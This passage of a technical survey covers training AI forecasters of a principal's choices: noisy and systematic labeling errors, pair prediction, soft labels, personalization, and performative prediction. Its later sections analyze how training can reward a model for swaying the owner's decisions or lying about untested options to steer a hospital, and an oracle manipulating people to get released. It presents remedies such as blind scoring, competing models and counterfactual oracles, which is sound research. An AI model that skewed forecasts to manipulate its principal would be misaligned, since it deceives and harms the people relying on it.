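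Few of these changes look like slips. In the second of the two studies, with 82 participants, answers to three uncontroversial comparisons differed from the usual answer at most 1% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% for three controversial ones. If people clicked the wrong patient equally often on easy and hard comparisons, slips would explain only about one percentage point of the 12 to 14. Participants were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in under 2% of trials. These results exclude sessions with failed attention checks, so less careful raters may slip more.

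*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, analyzed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when they found the comparison hard. Those who took longer to answer were also somewhat less stable. Models trained on people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since nobody can predict each time a nearly undecided person will change their answer.

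Some participants based their later decisions on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should arguably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which. A scoring rule doesn't settle it either, because it rewards predicting the answer the person gives when asked, whatever the reason for the change.

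Xu and colleagues object to assuming a fixed slip rate, since people are more likely to err on some comparisons than on others. Their method estimates a separate rate for each comparison from the length of the answers, the probability the model assigns to them, and the difference between the model's ratings of them. A judgment with an estimated slip rate of 50% has no effect on the training. Above 50%, training pushes the model towards the opposite of what the rater recorded. This makes sense if raters have a clear preference but record the wrong answer when distracted. But one judgment per comparison isn't enough to tell a torn rater from a distracted one, and the kidney studies suggest that people are often torn. The method could then discard real ambivalence as error, based partly on the model's own ratings and probabilities.

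### Systematic error

Suppose the order form shows the date of purchase next to the return window, and the owner always reads it as the date of delivery. She then refuses requests that are still in time. Her answers are consistent, so asking her twice doesn't reveal the mistake, and a model trained on them will learn to predict the refusals with near certainty. In Liu and Chen's terms, e₁ is 1 and e₀ is 0 for these requests. Because they add up to 1, no rescoring can recover what she would have chosen if she had read the form correctly.

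Fixing this requires changing the judgments themselves, so the shop owner needs a clearer form. To stop its simulated robot from only appearing to grasp an object, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

Stand-ins for the principal make systematic errors of their own. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in automated judges. Checking such a judge against a sample of human answers may not be enough if trainers then choose which cases it labels. Suppose a judge overstates approval by ten points for long complaints and understates it by ten points for short ones. The errors cancel on an even mix, but if the trainer mostly picks long complaints because they seem more informative, the model learns the overstatement. Du and colleagues estimate human preferences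 and the judge's bias together, and pick comparisons that help tell them apart. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, this reduced an estimate of the resulting loss by 29.1% compared with choosing comparisons as if the judges had no bias.

### Three sources of a 70% forecast

Even when the judgments contain no slips or systematic errors, a model may forecast 70% because the principal is fickle, because a panel is divided, or because the model can't predict which requests the principal always approves and which she always refuses. The best report is 0.7 in all three cases, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

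Asking the model to report its own uncertainty doesn't solve this. Suppose it states how likely it thinks each possible approval rate is, and the report earns L₁ if the owner approves and L₀ if she refuses. The expected score is mL₁ + (1 − m)L₀, where m is the average approval rate under the model's belief. A model that is sure the rate is 0.7 has the same m as one that thinks there is a 70% chance she always approves and a 30% chance she never does. Any given report therefore has the same expected score for both models, so no rule can give each of them a strict incentive to report its own belief. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reaches this conclusion for classification and for numerical prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point.

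### Predicting pairs of answers

That result assumes one answer per case. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each case. They train the model to forecast the first answer, then to forecast the second with the first as input. The first answer can improve the second forecast only if the model hasn't already learned the owner's chance of approval. Johnson and colleagues compare this use of the first answer to a student peeking at someone else's work.

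Let p be the forecast of an approval, and p′ the forecast of a second approval after seeing a first. The measure of ignorance is

V = p × (p′ − p).

If the owner approves every request of this kind with a probability of 0.7, her first answer doesn't help predict her second, so p′ is also 0.7 and V is zero. Suppose instead that the 70% is an average of 95% for customers she remembers and 45% for an equal number she doesn't, and the model can't tell them apart. A first approval suggests a remembered customer, which raises p′ to about 0.79. V is then 0.0625, the average squared distance between the forecast and the two true rates. If she instead always approves the same 70% of requests and never approves the rest, p′ is 1 and V is 0.21.

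The log score also works for the four possible outcomes of a pair, so training doesn't need a new kind of score. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated, it also has the right V, averaged over the cases it can't tell apart.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photos, each labeled by more than 50 people. The models predicted what share of people would choose each label and how far off those predictions were. In a harder version, the researchers scrambled the middle of each photo and added extra classes. The table compares each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error.

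| Method | Expected error | Actual error | Expected, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all variability as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The eight networks mostly agreed with one another even where they were wrong, so the error estimated from them was equally small on both versions. Pair prediction gave close estimates on both, with no loss of accuracy on the original photos. For text, Johnson and colleagues used a synthetic task about the digits of π. Their confidence measure filtered out false statements better than the alternatives, but it sometimes took values that a calibrated model could not produce.

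Developers can also use pairs to check models trained in other ways. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* how to use pairs to test whether a model's stated ignorance is accurate, and to correct it if not. If the developer adds a little random noise to the model's reports, the test's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs.

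The difference matters when a refund assistant decides whether to consult the owner. Her answer tells the assistant something about this request if V is high, but if V is near zero, her answer is just another random draw from probabilities the assistant already knows.

With a panel, the chance that both answers are approvals depends on who gives them. The table shows that chance for a large panel with an overall approval rate of 70%.

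| Source of the 70% | Same person twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Every member approves 70% of the time at random | 49% | 49% |
| 70% of members always approve, the rest never do | 70% | 49% |
| Everyone approves 70% of the requests and refuses the rest, and the model can't tell which | 70% | 70% |

Trainers who collect both kinds of pairs can tell the three apart. If the owner gives both answers on an afternoon when she is tired, her tiredness affects both and looks like something the model doesn't know about the request, but if she answers a week apart and is tired only once, it looks like fickleness. Independent slips also look like fickleness, so predicting pairs doesn't replace estimating the slip rate.

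### Disagreement as information

Liu and Chen's method assumes that each case has a true answer, which people report with errors. That assumption fits misclicks, but not a panel whose members want different things. For the photo labels, Johnson and colleagues instead made the split among labelers the prediction target. If a photo is ambiguous, predicting the split describes it better than predicting the majority's label with full confidence. The same is true of a panel that divides seven to three on a refund.

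A trainer can go wrong either by treating disagreement within a panel as slips or by treating it as real. Suppose that 90% of a panel favors a refund, 10% opposes it, and nobody slips. A trainer who assumes a slip rate of 10% would correct the forecast from 0.9 to 1, which leaves out the minority. Now suppose that the whole panel favors the refund but its members slip 10% of the time. A trainer who takes every answer at face value would get a forecast of 0.9, which wrongly implies that 10% oppose it. The trainer could tell these cases apart by asking the members who refused the refund again, since real opponents would repeat their answer and only a tenth of those who slipped would. Treating disagreement as real by default therefore seems safer, with corrections only for slips that repeated questions have measured.

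A single owner is harder to check in this way. If she refuses something on Monday and approves it on Thursday, she may have made a mistake, been unsure, or thought of something new. The quickest way to find out is to show her both answers and ask why they differ.

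## How many judgments does it take, and how close do trained models come?

Suppose the owner approves 70% of a certain kind of request, and one assistant forecasts 0.70 while another forecasts 0.72. It takes a surprisingly large number of her answers to show that the first assistant is better. Its log score is 0.069 higher than the other's after each refusal and 0.028 lower after each approval. On average it gains only 0.000978 per answer, while the standard deviation of the gain from one answer to the next is 0.04453. For the average gain over n answers to be two standard errors above zero, n has to be

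(2 × 0.04453 / 0.000978)² ≈ 8,300.

The Brier score needs about 8,400 judgments. A shop whose owner reviews one request in a hundred would have to handle more than 800,000 requests of this kind to collect that many.

The number is so large because 0.70 outscores 0.72 only if the approval rate among the scored answers is below about 71%. The sample must be large enough that 71% is two standard errors above the true rate of 70%. Larger errors take far fewer answers to detect. Under the log score, about 310 answers are enough to tell a forecast of 0.80 from a true rate of 0.70, and about 65 are enough for a forecast of 0.90.

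### Sharing information across cases

A model doesn't need thousands of answers to every kind of request, because what it learns from one case also changes its forecasts for others. If the trainer instead estimated the approval rate separately for each kind, 525 answers per kind would give a typical error of two percentage points, so fifty kinds would need about 26,000 answers.

Now suppose the owner's approval rate follows a formula with four adjustable numbers: a starting level and one weight each for the price, the delay and the customer's past returns. Fitting k such numbers to n answers loses about k/(2n) in expected log score, provided the formula has the right form. About 2,100 answers would then give the same average loss as the fifty separate estimates do with 26,000. If the formula is wrong, for example because the owner treats gifts differently, more answers won't remove that error.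 A language model has billions of weights, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly, but its earlier training on text has taught it a lot about what requests have in common.

### More cases or more answers per case?

A trainer with a fixed number of judgments has to decide how to divide them among prompts. Li and colleagues trained automated judges to state the probability that a rater would prefer the second of two responses to a prompt. They compared two datasets of 50,000 labels, one with ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts and the other with one label for each of 50,000 prompts.

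On the first dataset, they used supervised training to teach the model to output the share of the ten labels that favored the second response. On the second, they used GRPO with a Brier or log reward. The table shows the mean squared error on 1,000 other prompts, measured against the share of ten labels.

| Method | Training labels | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, with reasoning | none | 0.107 | 0.157 |
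| Supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest error on both models. The log reward did slightly better than supervised training on Gemma and slightly worse on Qwen. Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties near 0 and 1 made training unstable. *Temperature scaling*, which uses a single fitted number to soften all of a model's probabilities, takes much less compute than supervised training or the log reward, but it beat both on Gemma with an error of 0.084.

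The two datasets were used with different training methods, so the table alone can't show that more cases are better. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and it did worse than when trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each. This supports spreading labels across more cases. Extra answers to the same case make its label less noisy, while answers to new cases also show the model more of the situations it will meet.

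Li and colleagues cite the original GRPO method but don't say whether they kept its division by the standard deviation. If they did, training might work better with both rewards if that step were removed.

Even the best result, an error of 0.076, corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Chance variation in the ten test labels can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076, so the typical distance from the true probability was at least 23 points.

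The labels also came from Gemini, not people. Gemini answered each time as one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or someone who likes short answers, and the "everyday user" came up four times as often as any other. The experiment therefore shows how well one model can learn another's varied answers. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but this tests Gemma's verdicts, not its probabilities.

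Model-made labels can differ a lot from human ones. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked people to relabel computer-generated images of ambiguous digits. The most common human answer differed from the generated label on about a third of the images. Small networks learned the generated labels easily but had trouble matching the people's uncertainty.

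### How many people per case?

Some cases divide people more than others, and a trainer may want the model to predict which ones. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied how many labels this takes, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on between 3 and 100 labels per pair, then measured the KL divergence between the human and predicted distributions and how closely the model's uncertainty followed human disagreement from case to case. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority-vote labels to all 100 labels each number of labels achieved.

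| People per case | Matching the distribution | Ranking contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Matching the distribution mostly depends on the share of the most common answer, and a few people are enough to estimate that roughly. Ranking contested cases also depends on the rarer answers. If a case divides people 90 to 10, three labels will all agree 73% of the time, making the case look uncontested. Kohli found a similar pattern in 990 items, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. With three people per item, the model achieved 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution but only 62% of the improvement in ranking.

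These figures are consistent with the result that single labels on more cases work better. Kohli kept the set of cases fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money for seven extra labels per case would have been better spent on new cases. The experiment also used all 100 labels on a separate set of cases to decide when to stop training, which a developer on a small budget couldn't do.

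### Soft labels, hard labels and majority votes

A *soft label* records the share of people who gave each answer, such as 62% "implies", 25% "neither" and 13% "contradicts". A *hard label* records a single answer. Most comparisons of the two use the majority's answer as the hard label, which here would always be "implies". A strictly proper score then gives the best result to a forecast of 100% "implies". A trainer who collects ten labels per case and keeps only the majority's answer therefore can't teach a model the right distribution, although one randomly chosen person's answer per case would be enough.

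*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority votes on sentence pairs, polite and impolite messages, and photos. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the human distribution by 32% on average, without a significant loss of accuracy. On the politeness data, which had only 6.7 labels per message, the divergence fell from 0.430 to 0.361.

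*Label smoothing* is a simple way to make a model trained on majority votes less confident. The trainer takes a fixed share of the probability away from the majority's answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing, and none helped the model recognize contested cases. The correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement was at most 0.489, compared with 0.487 for plain majority votes and 0.643 for soft labels. Smoothing adds the same amount of uncertainty to every case. The strongest version matched the distribution slightly better than soft labels did on the most contested third of cases, but its divergence on the clearest third was more than twice as high.

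Majority votes also distort tests of calibration. Suppose a panel divides seven to three in favor of each of a hundred requests. The majority approves all hundred, so an assistant that correctly forecasts 0.7 every time has a calibration error of 0.3, while one that forecasts 1 has an error of zero. In Kohli's experiment, for example, calibration error measured against majority votes was 0.036 for the model trained on majority votes and 0.098 for the one trained on soft labels, although the second was much closer to the human distribution. Li and colleagues also measured calibration error against majority labels, so their squared errors are a better guide to whether the probabilities were honest.

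### How close models come to groups of people

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, trained automated judges on individual ratings from people. They left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts the judge's activations at one layer. For ratings on a scale, they used the *ranked probability score*, a proper rule that compares cumulative probabilities and so gives credit for near misses. Suppose the owner's choices, in order, are refusal, half refund and full refund, and she gives a full refund. Two assistants each gave a full refund a probability of 0.6, but the first put the remaining 0.4 on a half refund and the second put it on refusal. Their log scores are the same, but the first gets a ranked probability penalty of 0.16 and the second 0.32.

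Across 14 sets of ratings, Lyu and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and human distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.83 (no overlap). An unadjusted Qwen judge scored 0.565. The best method that only rescaled the judge's output scored 0.377, the add-on scored 0.352, and fine-tuning the model with about 88 times as many trainable parameters scored 0.338. The add-on transferred poorly from one set of ratings to another, and its advantage was inconsistent when there was little training data.

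Part of the remaining distance comes from the test data. If only three people rate each item, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the higher of two ratings, even a perfect 70/30 forecast will differ from their actual ratings by about 0.19 on average.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used choices instead of ratings in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. Their data covered about 14,500 choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain versus a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. A Qwen model reasoned about each choice and then predicted the share of people who would take each option. They trained it with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, and the reward was one minus the absolute gap between the predicted and observed shares.

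That reward is improper for single yes-or-no answers, but it works here because the target is the share among a group. The best report is the median of the shares that the trainer might observe, which is close to the true share if the group is large but can differ from it if the group is small. If each of five people has a 90% chance of choosing an option, all five will choose it 59% of the time, so the best report would be 1.

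On new gambles, the mean squared error was 0.0148 for reinforcement learning and 0.0144 for supervised training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both correspond to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. An earlier neural network designed for such choices did better, with an error of 0.0113. Reinforcement learning produced readable reasons for each prediction but required much more computation. With a weaker two-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning was clearly less accurate than supervised training, probably because the model failed to calculate each gamble's average payoff in its reasoning.

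### Predicting one person

A principal is often one person, and a model can match the distribution of answers in a population without being able to predict any one member's answer. For example, shuffling a model's predictions among the people in a survey would leave the overall distribution unchanged but assign each prediction to the wrong person.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict the individual answers of 1,052 Americans. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in surveys. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to General Social Survey questions that it hadn't seen them answer.

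| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often treat the last figure as a ceiling and divide a model's accuracy by it. On that measure, the interview-based model would score 92%, and predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. The interview-based model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

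A forecaster can predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them. If the shop owner approves a request with a probability of 0.7 each time she sees it, two of her answers will match only 58% of the time, but someone who always predicts approval will be right 70% of the time. The upper limit is the score of a forecaster who knows her exact probabilities.

The interviews didn't help with economic games, in which participants made choices about real money. The model's average error was 0.29 when it had the interview and survey, and 0.27 when it had only demographic facts. The average error for the participants' own repeated choices was 0.21.

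Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results on a wider range of questions. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the same 19 new studies to the people and their simulated "twins". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when the model had only demographic facts and 0.734 when it had no personal information. Within each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that in an earlier test, twins of people from the same pool had reached 87.7% of the human ceiling. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that a low average error on personality questionnaires was not by itself evidence that a model was predicting the individual.

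People's inconsistency explains only part of this weakness. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable, but the model's predictions accounted for only about 5%. Most of the stable part was specific to the person and the question, such as one person's unusual taste for jazz. People's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of that specific part, and the model about 10%.

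Fine-tuning made the predictions more varied without making them more personal. In one comparison, the spread of a model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-specific part it captured fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. A designer who checks only the spread could mistake this change for an improvement.

Subject matter probably explains some of the difference between these studies. Ahn and colleagues' model captured far more of the specific part on questions about policy support (13.4% of the variance) than on other questions (0.4%). The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and confidence in institutions, topics on which a long interview reveals a lot. A shop owner's view on opened packages may be harder to guess from her life story.

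Her own decisions on similar requests are likely to help more, and a trainer can combine them with what other owners do. Suppose approval rates for one kind of request vary between shops around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Knowing this is about as informative as seeing ten answers from a new owner, five of them approvals. If she then approves eight of her first ten requests, the best estimate of her rate is (8 + 5) / (10 + 10), or 65%. Across many such owners, the typical error after ten answers would be about 11 points, compared with 15 for estimates that use only each owner's answers.

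Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, applied this principle to a tutoring program. It learns which teaching styles a new student prefers from 24 choices between pairs of answers, starting from what earlier students chose. Compared with showing random pairs, it cut the avoidable loss from showing students answers they liked less by 44% to 48%, a little over half the reduction the same kind of model could achieve with each student's best settings known in advance. A language model simulated all the students, though, and real people may have less in common with one another than simulated ones do.

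## What happens when the prediction influences the choice?

A proper scoring rule rewards the true probabilities only if the forecast doesn't change them. This condition fails if the shop owner reads the assistant's forecast before she decides. Suppose that after seeing a forecast of p, she approves the request with probability

q = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The only forecast that comes true is two thirds, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.667 = 0.667. But other forecasts score better.

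| Forecast she sees | How often she approves | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 67% | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 76% | −0.56 | 0.18 |
| 0.96 | 87% | −0.45 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 90% | −∞ | 0.10 |

The expected log score is highest at a forecast of about 0.96. That forecast is nine percentage points too high, but it makes the owner much easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error lowers it. The best forecast under the Brier score is 1, even though the owner then still refuses one request in ten.

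As the report p rises, the expected log score changes at the rate

(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) + 0.7 × log(p / (1 − p)).

The part before the plus sign is the usual incentive to report the true probability, which is zero at a report of 0.667. The rest is the gain from influencing the owner's choice, which is still 0.49 at that report, so a higher report scores better. This gain is zero only at a report of 0.5, where approval and refusal earn the same score.

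People adopt a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme, and gave some of them suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they followed the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers graded the models against these labels, the models appeared to perform significantly better. Similarly, if a trainer lets the owner see the assistant's forecasts before she chooses, the scores could improve even if the assistant learns nothing about her.

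### Which training methods reward influence

Ordinary supervised training takes the owner's answer as given and adjusts the forecast to score better against it, so it doesn't reward the model for changing the answer. Suppose the owner approves 55% of the time when she sees a forecast of 0.5, and 83% of the time when she sees 0.9. Training then raises the first forecast and lowers the second, until the forecast settles at 0.67, where it matches her approval rate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes several training methods of this kind, which under suitable conditions lead to forecasts that match the probabilities they bring about.

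Reinforcement learning can reward a model for influencing the owner's choice. Suppose the model samples many forecasts, the owner sees each one before answering, and the algorithm reinforces the forecasts that led to high scores. Forecasts near 0.96 then do best on the log score. PPO would work this way, and so would *Q-learning*, which estimates the average score for each possible report and picks the report with the highest estimate.

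GRPO gives the model less incentive to influence the owner's choice if it scores a whole group of forecasts against one answer. If the owner answers without seeing any forecast, the forecasts can't influence her answer. Even if she sees one and it makes her answer more predictable, similar forecasts in the group also score higher, so subtracting the group's average removes most of the gain.

Developers can also reward influence by choosing between finished models. Suppose a shop tries two assistants for a month, one reporting 0.67 on these requests and the other 0.96, and the owner reads the forecasts of both. The second gets the better average log score, so a developer who picks the higher scorer will keep the one that sways her. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other ways a model could come to influence the choices it predicts. For example, a model trained on historical records,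 which it can't influence, might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and then do the same with a live owner whose choices it can influence.

### Changing the scoring rule

Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are called *performative*. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation when the outcome is yes or no, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any such rule, there is an owner whose response has exactly one self-consistent forecast, but a different forecast scores better. If the owner's response is smooth and otherwise drawn at random from a broad range, the probability that the highest-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts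 of complete certainty.

The size of the error depends on how strongly she responds to the forecast. Under the Brier score, the best report for a yes-or-no choice can be wrong by at most half the slope of her response. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises her approval rate by two, the slope is 0.2 and the error can be as large as ten points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random responses with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven points of probability from one outcome to another.

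For yes-or-no choices, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more choices, such as approval, refusal and store credit, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. These results assume that the forecaster knows how the owner will respond and maximizes its expected score.

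Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, offer a way round this that needs more than one answer per forecast. The expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and influence pays because it shrinks q(1 − q), the part that measures how unpredictable the owner is. With two independent answers to the same forecast, the trainer can remove that part by multiplying the two errors together:

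(y₁ − p) × (y₂ − p),

where each y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The average of this product is (p − q)², which is smallest when the forecast matches her behavior. In the example, 0.67 now beats 0.96. Independence is hard to arrange, though, because an owner who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it.

Self-consistency is also a weak standard when several different forecasts would be accurate if published. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate if published. The corrected penalty is zero for each, and even the ordinary log score is the same for 10% as for 90%. With supervised training, the result depends on the starting forecast, not on which outcome is better. A forecast that starts at 50% would drift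 down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once people act on it. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% would therefore lower the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less would leave it at 90%. Supervised training would keep pushing the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A model that maximized its expected score would report exactly 70%, the highest forecast at which these patients don't get extra care, and nine in ten of them would die.

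The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and choose the option with the lower risk. But if it scores only the forecast for the chosen option, the model can still score better by lying. Suppose the true risks are 20% with extra care and 90% without it. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to give extra care, and the model's expected log score is −0.50. If the model falsely reports a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the honest 90% forecast has an expected score of −0.33, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. The hospital never tests the false forecast because it doesn't give the extra care. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

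One solution is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a principal who follows an expert's recommendation and then pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome. They prove that the payment must work like selling the expert shares in the principal's success. In the hospital, let y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and let m be the expert's forecast of survival under the recommended treatment. A suitable payment is

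m × y − m²/2.

The expert in effect buys m shares that each pay 1 if the patient survives, at a price that rises with each share. If the true chance of survival is s, the expected payment is ms − m²/2, which is highest at m = s, where it equals s²/2. Recommending extra care (s = 0.8) earns 0.32 on average and withholding it (s = 0.1) earns 0.005, so the expert does best by recommending the care and reporting 80% survival.

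Payments of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. If patients could recover fully, survive with a disability or die, the hospital could learn the average value of the treatment but not the probability of each outcome. Boeken and colleagues show that the hospital can also reward accurate probabilities if it knows that the options differ in expected value by more than some minimum. It then pays the expert the value of the outcome plus a strictly proper score too small to make recommending a worse option pay better.

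Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal always follows the recommendation and can measure how good the result is for her. The second assumption is a serious limitation for a model that is supposed to learn what its principal wants, because a shop owner who could measure how good every outcome is for her would have less need for a forecast of her choices. Hudson adds that outcomes may change what the principal values or her ability to report it.

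Hudson's own solution requires only the principal's ranking of the possible forecasts. Two models forecast the outcome of each option, and each model's reward is its own score minus the other's. Suppose both hospital models falsely report a 95% risk with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and the models' scores are equal, so both rewards are zero. If one model switches to the honest 20%, and the hospital goes by the more favorable forecast for each option, the patients get the care. The honest model's expected log score is then −0.50 and the other's is −2.41, so the honest model gains 1.91 and the other loses the same amount. A model gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easy prediction, because that helps both models equally. Overpromising doesn't help it either, since the hospital would act on the promise and the other model could gain from the error.

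Subtracting the rival's score from a model's own doesn't reward the model for differing from its rival, as a prize for the best score would. Once the hospital has decided, a model's forecast can't affect its rival's score, so each model faces an ordinary proper scoring rule. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the principal takes the option she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition achieves that.

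The proof assumes that both models know the true probabilities and settle into an equilibrium. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson relaxed the first assumption by letting two slightly different versions of the same network compete. A model trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate overall, and the principal's results levelled off early. Competition prevented this. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

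### Scoring only blind judgments

When the model forecasts the owner's own choice, the trainer can use a simpler remedy and score forecasts only on randomly drawn requests. The owner reviews these requests without seeing the forecast or anything the assistant has done because of it. The forecast then can't influence her choice, so the 0.7 in the response formula becomes zero. If she approves 70% of these requests, a forecast of 70% gets the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. She may still read forecasts for other requests, as long as the trainer never scores those forecasts against the choices she makes after reading them.

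The trainer must draw the cases to be scored after the model has made its forecast. If the trainer chose them beforehand, they might differ from the others in a way the model could detect, such as the time of day or a flag in the record, and the model could forecast well only on those. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that a late and unpredictable draw rules this out. Any request might become a training case, and the model can't tell which ones will when it answers, so a model that does well on the scored cases must also do well on the others.

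He thought that most systems wouldn't need such strict precautions, and that researchers would rarely need secure random numbers to pick the cases. The strict version mattered to him because it shows that supervised learning can work, even for very powerful systems, despite differences between training and use, such as patterns in the training data that don't hold later.

Review can still miss faults that affect only rare kinds of request. If the owner reviews one request in a hundred and a fault affects 50 requests a year, the chance that she reviews even one of them that year is about 40%. By the time she finds the fault, the forecast will also have already been in use.

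### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, arrived at the same design while addressing a different concern. They assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. When it does, an automatic system waits for the outcome, then rewards the oracle with a proper score. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, its best answer is a forecast of what would happen in that case.

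Researchers tested this by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read the forecasts but stayed well above zero when people did.

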